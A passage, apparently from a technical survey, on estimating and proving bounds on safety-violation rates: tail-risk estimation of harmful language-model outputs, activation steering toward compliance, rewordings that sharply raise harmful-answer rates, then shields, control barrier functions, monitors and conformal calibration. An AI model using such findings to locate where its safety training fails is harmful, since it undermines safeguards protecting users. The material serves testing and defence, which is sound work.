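Both systems failed about once in 100 runs, a rate that random testing can also measure, so these results don't show how well the workflow performs when failures occur once in a million runs. DNV also notes that any bound depends on how well the simulator matches the real system and on whether the assumed operating conditions are right.

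### Rising steps of severity

Another method estimates how often a rare failure occurs by working up to it through milder versions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power.

Eshra and colleagues' program generates a batch of random prompts and keeps a fixed share, say the tenth with the longest answers. It makes small random changes to these prompts and accepts a change only if the new answer is still above the length cut-off for that tenth. This produces a full batch of prompts with long answers, and the program again keeps the top tenth. If 30 of 100 prompts reach the target length after two such rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and requires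 no access to the model's internals.

The probability refers to the researchers' artificial prompts, which are strings of tokens that a program derives from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. The researchers say it is not an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs failures whose severity rises gradually. If a safety filter fails only on prompts with one particular code word, there are no milder failures to lead the program to that word.

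### Importance sampling for a language model

A chat model usually chooses each token at random, using probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the prompts. When it instead chose tokens at random and answered each prompt 10,000 times, 74% of the prompts got at least one harmful answer. A tester who took only one answer per prompt would count most of these prompts as safe.

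To avoid generating 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with compliance. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model, divided by its probability under the version they sampled from. They mixed in the original model so that every possible answer had some chance of being sampled.

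The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating a probability of about one in 10,000 took 500 answers. But the brute-force comparison used 10,000 answers per prompt, too few to confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion. Outside testers can't use the method on a closed model because it requires the model's weights.

The estimates also varied widely with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how often users will see harmful answers.

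These tests covered models without a separate safety filter. A developer could apply the method to a filtered model by counting a harmful answer as a failure only if the filter lets it through.

### A lower bound that needs no luck

Sampling has to produce a harmful answer to show that one is possible. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove that possibility by calculation instead. They bound the probability that a given model, with one fixed prompt and fixed settings, produces an answer that a judge labels harmful. Answers in their experiments could be up to 128 tokens long.

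All possible answers form a tree that starts from the empty answer. Each branch adds one token, with the probability the model assigns to it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that answer. Nobody can examine the whole tree, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

The program therefore expands the most promising branch first, based on the branch's probability and how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers. When the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops expanding the branch, since every continuation also counts as harmful. Unvisited branches could only add to the total, so it never exceeds the true probability, even if the program searched badly, and it needs no confidence level.

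A total above zero proves that the model can produce harmful answers, and the program also returns those answers. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million. At that rate, a tester sampling answers at random would need around 7 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. The program generated 1,000 tokens, about as many as eight full-length answers. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one H100, a high-end AI processor.

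The proof is only as reliable as the judge that decides which responses are harmful, and in most of the experiments the judge was a list of words. For a question about how to rob a bank, the list included "gun" and "tunnel", so a warning about armed robbery could count as harmful.

The lower bound can also be far too low to serve as an estimate. With one setting for the bank question, 8.6% of randomly sampled answers were harmful, while the lower bound was 4 in a billion. In another experiment it was about 8 in 10^40, which refutes a claim of exactly zero but has no practical meaning. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a harmful answer from an unfiltered model is almost always possible in principle. A nonzero lower bound is more informative when the settings exclude all but the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, as they did here, or when a filter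 blocks some answers.

Nazeri and colleagues still use Clopper-Pearson for the upper bound. When none of the random answers was harmful, these upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28% because the sample was small. The new method can therefore disprove a zero-violation claim but not support one.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

Developers also want to know how a model will behave when it receives far more prompts than they tested. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, say the closest earlier work to theirs is by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who in 2024 estimated the chance that a random prompt makes a model produce one particular token. Jones and colleagues forecast broader kinds of behaviour.

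One method measures how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test, and looks at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. It then assumes that −ln p, where p is the highest probability, follows a power law in the number of prompts, so every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

For example, the worst prompt in 100 might have a probability p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 might have a probability of one in 100,000. This tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 5/6, from 13.8 to 11.5. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold increases gives 8.0 for the worst prompt in 100,000, a probability of about 0.034%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest values rather than using two points.

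They tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and they used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). Fitting a bell curve to all the test prompts, instead of a line to the worst ten, gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250).

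The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a program can calculate that without generating answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

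The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from refusals. The largest deployments in the experiments were less than 1,000 times the size of the test, and a popular chat service would need a much longer extrapolation. Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for an individual forecast. A high forecast is a good reason to fix a filter before release, but a low one can't replace a 95% upper bound, especially since a third of the forecasts were too low.

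## Guarantees by proof and the assumptions they need

A test with no violations, however long, still leaves an upper bound above zero on the violation rate, and Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, notes that robot demonstrations typically involve only ten to 100 trials. A proof can support a claim that violations never happen because it covers every sequence of events its model allows, including those no tester would think to try.

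A zero-violation claim about a real machine can be false if one of the proof's assumptions is false, so readers need to know how the proof works and what it assumes.

### Shields as safety games

A shield is a safety filter that engineers calculate in advance, usually from a finite-state model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the calculation as a game. The agent chooses an action, the environment chooses one of the results that the model allows, and the agent loses if the system ever reaches an unsafe state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, the calculation gives a rare gust of wind the same weight as a common one.

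Suppose a drone is at a junction next to a one-way alley. The alley is three cells long and ends at a wall, and the drone can neither turn nor stop inside it. Hitting the wall is the only unsafe state. A program works backwards from there:

1. It marks the last cell of the alley, because every action there leads to the wall.
2. It marks the middle cell, because every action there leads to the last cell.
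3. It marks the first cell for the same reason.
4. It checks the junction. The drone can pass the alley on the near side, where the wind may push it in, or on the far side, where the wind can't. The far side is safe whatever the wind does, so the junction stays unmarked. Nothing else changes, and the program stops.

The program marks a state if, for every action the system could take, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a marked state. The unmarked states form the "winning region", and the shield allows only actions that keep the system there whatever the environment does. At the junction, it blocks both entering the alley and passing on the near side, even though a crash would come several moves later.

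Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, and every result of that action is also unmarked. A system that starts in the winning region, the set of unmarked states, therefore never leaves it.

Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and current methods can handle billions of states. Engineers make models smaller by leaving out features they think don't affect safety. For a drone, they might leave out temperature. If cold weather then weakens the battery, the shield may allow a flight that the drone can't finish.

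If the wind could push the drone into the alley from either side, the program would mark the junction as well. In some models it marks every state, and no shield exists. The usual solution is to weaken the safety requirement, for instance by accepting a small estimated probability of a crash. A later report of zero violations refers to this weaker requirement.

### Control barrier functions

Vehicles and robot arms move continuously, so engineers often use a control barrier function (CBF) instead of a list of states. This is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. To leave the safe set, the system would have to bring h below zero, so the filter limits how fast h can fall:

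dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

The designer chooses the positive number γ. While h is large, it may fall quickly, but once it reaches zero it must not fall further. Some designs replace γ × h with another increasing function of h.

Consider a vehicle driving towards a wall at 10 m/s that can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A filter that checks only the present distance d would accept this vehicle at 9 metres from the wall, where it can no longer avoid a crash. The function h = d is therefore not valid. A valid function subtracts the stopping distance:

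h = d − v²/10

If the vehicle brakes at b m/s², the distance falls by v metres per second while the stopping distance falls by v × b/5, so

dh/dt = v × (b/5 − 1)

With γ = 1 per second, the filter's condition becomes b ≥ 5 × (1 − h/v). At 10 m/s, this gives the following minimum braking.

| Distance to the wall | h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 | 4 m/s² |
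| 10 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

The filter passes the driver's command if it meets the condition. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that does:

choose the command u that minimizes |u − requested command|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

At 15 metres, the filter applies 2.5 m/s² of braking if the driver is coasting and changes nothing if the driver is already braking at 3 m/s². For a robot with several motors, a computer solves the same kind of problem at every control step.

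Inside the safe set, this filter never needs more than the 5 m/s² that the brakes can deliver. Kim calls a function that has only been proposed a "candidate". It becomes a valid barrier function once someone shows that every state in the claimed safe set has an available command that meets the condition. Without that step, the safety theorem means only that the system is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

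### How the assumptions fail

The table shows what happens to the vehicle when one assumption at a time is false. For simplicity, the filter here applies full braking when its calculated h reaches zero and otherwise does nothing.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Model | On a wet road, the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 | It needs 12.5 m to stop, and braking from 10 m it hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
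| Specification | The rule covers the wall ahead but not the lorry behind | The vehicle stops in time and the lorry hits it |
| Sensing | The speedometer shows 9 m/s | Braking starts at 8.1 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 4.4 m/s |
| Input limits | The designer assumed brakes of 10 m/s² | Braking starts at 5 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |
| Sampling time | The filter checks the state only every 0.1 seconds | Braking may start as late as 9 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 3.2 m/s |
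| Relative degree | The designer used h = d | The brakes have no direct effect on dh/dt, so the filter can't correct it |
| Safe starting state | Someone switches on the filter 6 m from the wall | The vehicle hits the wall at 6.3 m/s |

On the wet road, the proof for 10 metres is still mathematically correct, but it no longer applies to this vehicle. The model should also include other moving objects. In a simulation by Kim, a robot that could change its velocity instantly drove among 20 moving obstacles. Over 500 episodes, it collided in 19.4% without a filter and in 10.8% with one based on a barrier function. Kim suggests that the conditions for several obstacles can conflict, leaving no command that meets them all, and that the filter's time steps add errors.

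A filter can also enforce the written rule and still make the system fail in a way the rule doesn't cover. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three variables. The command controls how fast x₂ changes, x₂ is the rate of change of x₁, and the third variable follows

dx₃/dt = x₃ + 3x₁ + x₂

The rule requires x₁ to stay at or above zero. To enforce it, the filter keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ from going negative. Their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is then never negative, so once x₃ is positive, it grows at a rate at least equal to its own value. If x₃ starts at 1, it exceeds 22,000 after ten seconds. Without the filter, the original controller brings all three variables to rest. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter in this case.

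They found similar behaviour in a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away. They propose "minimum-phase conditions" to detect such problems. These test whether the variables outside the rule can remain stable while the filter enforces it. If a system meets the conditions and some further requirements, a suitable controller keeps every variable bounded. One solution is to give the filter a second control and require it to also stabilize the remaining variables.

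A proof also assumes that the measured state is correct. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model labels "collision" and still let it hit a building that the camera didn't detect. If the detector misses one wall in 1,000, the proof doesn't cover the drone's approaches to those walls, so the developer has to measure the detector's miss rate, as for any other classifier.

Input limits matter most when a designer defines the safety condition using distance alone. A common method then limits the vehicle's speed to γ times its distance from the wall. A vehicle driving at that limit has to brake at γ times its speed. With γ = 0.5 and a speed of 10 m/s, this is 5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. With γ = 1, it is 10 m/s², and no available command meets the filter's condition.

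Kim advises caution with large values of γ, but Choi and colleagues needed a large value in their cart example. A controller designed to meet their conditions still let the cart drift at γ = 2 but stabilized it at γ = 10. Their analysis assumes no limit on the available force, so a designer who follows it must check separately that the motors can produce the commanded force.

Every proof of this kind also requires the system to start in a safe state. Kim illustrates this with an object at the wall, moving towards it at the speed of light. Under a theorem that assumes a safe controller exists, the object would count as safe, although no limited braking force could stop it in time. A gust or a sensor fault can also put a system outside the safe set during operation. The designer then needs a fallback, such as braking or landing, which the original proof doesn't cover.

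### How often the filter has to check

Barrier-function proofs usually assume that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a computer does so at intervals and holds the command in between. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, derive a limit on the interval. In simplified form, it is

Δt ≤ (1/L) × ln(1 + e × L/s)

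Here s is the fastest rate at which the state can change, e is how far it may safely move between checks, and L measures how strongly that rate depends on the current state. If s is 10 units per second, e is 0.5 units and L is 1 per second, the interval can be at most 0.049 seconds, so the filter must run at least 21 times a second.

Engineers can increase e by shrinking the safe set, which leaves the system some room when a check comes late. But e also depends on how sharply the filter's command changes with the state. If a tiny movement can switch the command from full acceleration to full braking, e is close to zero, and no practical interval between checks is short enough.

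### Filters that become inactive

A filter of this kind can stop restricting commands without any error message. In the braking example, suppose the vehicle has stopped with its bumper at the wall, so d, v and h are all zero. Then dh/dt = v × (b/5 − 1) is zero whatever the driver does, so every command meets the condition. If the driver presses the accelerator, the filter passes the command on, and the vehicle pushes into the wall until at least the next check.

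This is a problem of relative degree, the number of times an engineer has to differentiate h before the command appears. For h = d, the first derivative is −v and the braking command first appears in the second derivative, so the relative degree is two. Methods for this case usually assume that the relative degree is the same everywhere. That assumption fails for h = d − v²/10, because the command appears in the first derivative only while the vehicle is moving.

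Brunke and colleagues show that such states are common. In many simple models of machines, the command acts in the same way in every state. If a system has this property and a bounded safe set described by a single smooth function, the filter must be inactive somewhere inside the set. Near these states, the command may affect dh/dt so little that the filter still restricts nothing.

The result is often rapid switching, called chattering. While inactive, the filter lets the system cross the boundary. It then becomes active again and pushes the system back, and the cycle repeats. Brunke and colleagues propose using two or more barrier functions whose inactive states don't overlap, so at least one always restricts the command.

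In a simulation, the filter with one function chattered and left the safe set even with 10,000 corrections a second, while the filter with two functions stayed inside. At 100 corrections a second, the behaviour was similar, but the proof no longer applied. The safety margins the proof required were so large that the filter sometimes had no command available.

They also flew a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, with each filter running 60 times a second and the position controller set to follow the same unsafe path. With one barrier function, the quadrotor oscillated and left the safe set, and with two it stayed inside. Brunke and colleagues don't show that 60 corrections a second meets their limit for this aircraft, so the successful flight is evidence that the design helps, but it doesn't demonstrate their guarantee.

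A developer who claims zero violations should show that the filter restricted commands where it needed to. The developer can check this before use by sampling states throughout the safe set and calculating how strongly the command affects dh/dt in each. For complicated systems, sampling can miss small regions of the safe set.

### A flawed argument in four steps

Kim's review, from March 2026, describes a pattern that combines several of these mistakes:

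1. The paper states a safety theorem for a general class of systems, including machines with inertia.
2. It proposes a function based on geometry, such as the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of a safe radius.
3. It builds a filter that uses this function to correct commands.
4. It concludes that the system is safe.

The experiments use a robot model that can stop instantly. A function based on distance is usually valid for such a model, because a command of zero keeps the robot where it is. Even if the experiments show no collisions, they don't test the claim about machines with inertia.

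Kim demonstrated the difference in simulations with ten fixed obstacles, running 100 trials for each setting. The comparison was a simple check that only predicted whether the robot would touch an obstacle within the next 0.01 or 0.02 seconds.

| Simulated robot | Filter | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops instantly | Barrier function | 0% |
| Stops instantly | Simple check | 0% |
| Has inertia | Simple check | 87–93% |
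| Has inertia | Barrier function, cautious settings | 0% |
| Has inertia | Barrier function, most aggressive setting | 50–82% |

A much cruder filter also had zero collisions when the robot could stop instantly, so that result is weak evidence for a barrier function. The cautious settings did better than the simple check on the harder robot, but 100 trials without a collision still leave an upper bound of about 3% on the collision rate for each setting.

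Kim names no paper that follows the four steps and gives no count, so the review doesn't show how common the mistake is. The simple model can also be reasonable, because many robot arms have a fast motor controller that closely follows the requested speed, and an arm that moves slowly may stop almost at once. The paper's claim should then cover only those low speeds, and the paper should show how closely the arm follows its commands.

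### Robust filters and monitored assumptions

Because models are imperfect, a robust barrier function covers a range of conditions instead of a single value. If braking may be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the designer uses h = d − v²/8, which requires 12.5 metres of clear road at 10 m/s. On dry days, when the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², this is 2.5 metres more than it needs. The proof now assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² instead of exactly 5, an assumption that can still fail on ice.

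In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) built a robust filter for a small quadcopter. At each control step, the program simulates a backup controller for the next five seconds under 64 sampled disturbance sequences and builds the barrier function from the worst result. The disturbances stand for the differences between the simple model and the real aircraft.

Knoedler and colleagues flew six random paths with an obstacle placed where the path was densest. At the same setting, an ordinary filter that ignored the model errors collided every time, while the robust filter never did. Six flights without a collision would, on their own, only put an upper bound of 39% on the collision rate. The result is more convincing because the ordinary filter failed on the same six paths and so serves as a positive control. The ordinary filter also avoided the obstacle when its settings were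 cautious enough, but Knoedler and colleagues note that designers can't easily know these settings in advance.

The robust filter's guarantee also has limits. Knoedler and colleagues acknowledge that 64 samples don't cover every possible disturbance, and that the simulated period must be long enough. In their simulated Segway tests, looking five seconds ahead led to unsafe paths, while ten seconds was enough. A simulated race car still had a crash rate of 9% with the robust version, compared with 12% for the ordinary version and 80% for a controller without a barrier function.

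Developers can also monitor the assumptions while the system runs. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They list six assumptions behind its safety proof:

- the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers
- it responds to commands as the model predicts
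- the error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a limit
- the errors in the measured position and direction of the pipeline stay within limits
- the detector misses no obstacle
- the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and a logical formula combines those that matter at the moment. While the detector reports no obstacle, the main danger is that it has missed one. Once it reports an obstacle, a false report and an error in the distance matter more. Ruchkin and colleagues explain this correctly, but their printed formula swaps the two detection assumptions, so a monitor built from it would check for missed obstacles only after the detector had reported one.

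The paper sets out a plan and doesn't report tests of the complete monitor. The vehicle can't observe its true distance from an obstacle, so a monitor has to infer whether the measured distance is right. Murky water may also cause a false report, a missed obstacle and a wrong distance at the same time, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be misleading.

A warning must also come early enough to prevent the violation. If the vehicle is approaching the wall at 10 m/s and the monitor detects at 11 metres that the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the warning is too late, because the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop. Engineers who rely on a monitor have to allow for the time it takes to detect a false assumption and for the weaker response that follows.

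### Doubt about the proof

Nobody can be completely certain that a proof is correct, that the software follows it and that every assumption holds. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, show how this doubt limits what a developer can claim. Let x be the probability that the argument is wrong, and y the highest probability of failure per trial if it is right. In the worst case, a system with a wrong argument fails every time:

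worst-case failure probability = (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If x is 1% and y is one in a million, the result is 0.01 + 0.000001 − 0.00000001 = 0.01000099, or about one in 100. This is about 10,000 times the rate in the proof. Lowering y even to zero makes almost no difference, because nearly all of the risk comes from the doubt. The developer can support an overall claim of one in a million this way only if their doubt about the argument is itself less than one in a million.

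Small doubts also add up. If a proof needs seven assumptions and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is about 93.2%. The doubt x is then at least 6.8%, not counting possible errors in the mathematics or the software.

The worst case is deliberately pessimistic, since a system with a flawed proof rarely fails every time. Suppose other evidence shows that the filter would fail at most once in 1,000 trials even if the proof were wrong. The failure probability is then at most 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. A developer with both a proof and good reason to expect few failures without it can therefore claim a much lower failure probability than the proof alone supports.

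The 1% doubt applies to all the trials together, because the argument is either right or wrong for all of them. It doesn't mean that one trial in 100 will fail. Over 1,000 trials, the worst-case chance of at least one failure is about 1.1%. If each trial instead had an independent 1% chance of failure, at least one failure would be almost certain.

Clean trials can reduce the doubt quickly because they rule out a system that fails every time. Bishop and colleagues start from a stated belief and assume the worst prior that fits it, as in the method for driverless cars. For x = 1% and y = one in a million, their formula gives these results.

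| Clean trials | Worst-case probability that the next trial fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 100 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 213,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 730,000 |

These figures are much lower than the rule of three gives because they include the developer's 99% confidence in the argument before the test. As with the cars, clean trials can't support a claim stricter than the stated goal, here y, unless the developer also states a probability that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think that for a simple system with a formal proof, experts may find this probability easier to judge than an extremely small failure rate.

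Such doubts affected the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original target for the software that shuts down the reactor was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this target with enough confidence. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. Regulators accepted the revised claim, and extensive testing after licensing supported it with high confidence.

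As with the rule of three, the trials must resemble actual use, so 10,000 clean stops on dry roads do not reduce the doubt about wet roads. A developer can reduce that doubt by measuring braking on a wet road, which may take only a few runs.

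## Guarantees that hold only with a stated probability

A developer who can't describe a system exactly enough to prove that it never fails may still be able to prove a limit on how often it fails. These limits usually come from data, such as labelled prompts or recorded robot runs. The reader has to check which event the stated probability refers to.

### Setting a threshold by rank

Conformal calibration gives a classifier a proven average miss rate. For example, a developer might have 99 harmful prompts held out of training and accept missing 5% of new ones.

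1. The classifier scores each of the 99 prompts, with higher scores for more suspicious text.
2. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The developer multiplies the tolerance by n + 1, which gives 0.05 × 100 = 5. A result that isn't a whole number is rounded down.
4. The fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the filter blocks every prompt that scores at least that high.

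If a new harmful prompt comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, which happens 5% of the time. Tied scores can only lower this rate. This reasoning relies on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new prompts would not change the probability of any result. The 5% limit holds even with a poor classifier, but a poor classifier will need a low threshold and raise many false alarms.

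Some papers count from the other end. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses the rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerance. For the 99 prompts, this gives the same score, the 95th from the top.

A tolerance of 1% requires at least 99 prompts, and a tolerance of 0.1% requires at least 999. With a tolerance of zero, the rank is zero no matter how many prompts the developer collects, so the method can only give a setting that blocks everything.

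The guarantee covers only the kind of case used for calibration. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated three email classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails to keep false alarms below 1%. This calibration doesn't limit the share of phishing and spam that gets through.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary → conformal | Misses, ordinary → conformal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on such emails | 0.8% → 0.6% | 0.4% → 0.5% |
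| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 6.2% → 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% → 0.1% | 11.3% → 43.6% |

The two chat models lost more because they gave only 11 and 10 different scores, so their thresholds could be adjusted only in large steps. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and reduced its misses to 26.8%, with false alarms at 0.5%.

### What the 5% leaves out

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 prompts that the developer might have collected. The developer has only one set, and the threshold based on it may miss more than 5%. The true miss rate is above 5% in about 44% of such sets and above 9% in one set in 20.

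A developer who wants 95% confidence that their own filter's miss rate is at most 5% has to use the second-lowest score as the threshold instead. The true miss rate is then above 5% in 3.9% of sets, but the filter raises more false alarms. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses a binomial test of this kind to choose settings for a language model in autonomous control, and corrects for trying several settings.

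The average also doesn't show how the miss rate varies between situations, so a filter with a 5% miss rate can still miss every request of one rare kind.

The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. Bista and colleagues explain that the limit rises by the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If this distance is 3 percentage points, a limit of 1% becomes 4%. Developers rarely know the distance in advance.

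A calibrated threshold can raise many more false alarms when request templates and source formats change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 replies from each of two models. On legitimate tasks with new templates and formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). Raising the threshold to its calibrated level also cut detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

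### A tolerance that adjusts during use

The steps of a robot's journey are not exchangeable, because each one depends on the last. Adaptive conformal inference, a method from 2021, handles this by changing the tolerance after every step. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) used it to build a filter called Adaptive Conformal Filtering, which they describe in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*.

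The filter relies on a learned function that gives each state a safety value. It predicts the value that would follow the proposed action and subtracts a margin for error. If the result is too low, a learned backup controller takes over. After the step, the filter recalculates the value from the new camera image. If the prediction was too high by more than the margin, the step counts as an error. The filter then updates its tolerance α:

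new α = old α + λ × (target − error)

Here error is 1 if the step has an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target error rate of 20% and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α by 0.04, which increases the margin, and a step without an error raises α by 0.01. The two changes balance when one step in five has an error.

Over T steps, the share of errors can differ from the target by at most

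(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λ × T)

where α₁ is the starting value. If α₁ is also 20%, this comes to 17/T. Over 600 steps, at most 22.8% can be errors, but over the first 21 steps all of them can be. The guarantee is therefore useful only in the long run, and a robot may crash well before then.

The theorem implies that, in the long run, the main controller's actions bring the learned safety value below its threshold in at most 20% of steps, but it doesn't bound the number of crashes. Huriot and colleagues call the result a "soft safety guarantee" and don't claim that the backup controller is safe.

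The filter was tested on a Dubins car, a simple simulated car that drives forward and steers, and on a harder driving task from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tests. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per run with a 20% target. Runs lasted about 600 steps for the Dubins car and 1,000 in Safety Gymnasium.

| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
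| Dubins car, same conditions as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Dubins car, random steering errors | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Dubins car, random changes of speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Dubins car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

The zero-violation result comes from 16 runs, so the true share of runs with an unsafe step could still be as high as 17%. A step counts as unsafe only if the learned function gives it a low value, so any errors in that function affect both the filter and the violation count.

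In Safety Gymnasium, the car reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 1.20 with the adaptive filter. A stricter target of 10% reduced the unsafe steps to 19.9 and the goals to 0.80. Huriot and colleagues describe the loss as at most 30%, but that is relative to the fixed threshold. Both filters lost about 80% of the goals the car reached without a filter.

### When the filter changes its own conditions

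In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested the same adaptive filter on a simulated car crossing a slippery patch, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The filter's error score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle. The safety function was trained on a world model (a learned simulator of the car and its surroundings) that contained no slippery patch. The filter compared the function's predictions only with other values from the same function, so it didn't detect that both were wrong.

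Their own filter compares the state the world model predicted with the state it infers from the new camera image. The difference between the two rose sharply on the patch, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The guarantee for this filter also limits how often prediction errors exceed the filter's margin. On a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin, the settings allowed this in up to a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps, and the limit held with only 75% probability. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

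They also warn that filtering can break the exchangeability on which their theorem depends. If the calibration runs contain no recovery actions, every intervention takes the robot into situations that the calibration didn't cover. The guarantee may then fail just when the filter acts. A developer can record new calibration runs with the filter switched on, but if these change the threshold, the robot will behave differently again, so the final version needs a test on fresh runs.

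### Shields from estimated probabilities

The shield for the drone at the junction needed a model of everything the wind could do. If a specification allows a small chance of failure, the shield also needs the probability of each possible outcome, which engineers usually have to estimate.

A point estimate can be badly wrong. If an agent tries a move ten times without slipping, the estimated probability of slipping is zero, and a shield that uses this estimate treats the move as perfectly safe. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use Clopper-Pearson intervals and build the shield for the worst probabilities within them.

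To give 95% confidence in all the intervals at once, the 5% chance of error is divided among all the possible transitions. With 1,000 possible transitions, a slip that never occurred in ten tries could still have a probability of up to 65%. After 20,000 tries without a slip, that upper limit falls to 0.053%.

In tests on six simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the shields based on intervals met the required safety probability. Those based on point estimates often fell below it at small and moderate sample sizes, although they often earned high rewards. The interval shields were more cautious and earned less until they had more data. In one task, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

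The required probability was 99% in one task, 95% in another and 50% in the other four. A shield can therefore meet its specification in those four tasks even if half of all episodes end in a violation. Support for the two stricter targets comes mostly from the proof, because the measurements alone are weak evidence. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 18%.

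Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume in their proof either that engineers know which results can occur or that every possible result has a known minimum probability, because no number of samples can show that a result is impossible. They also need a simulator that can try every action in every state.

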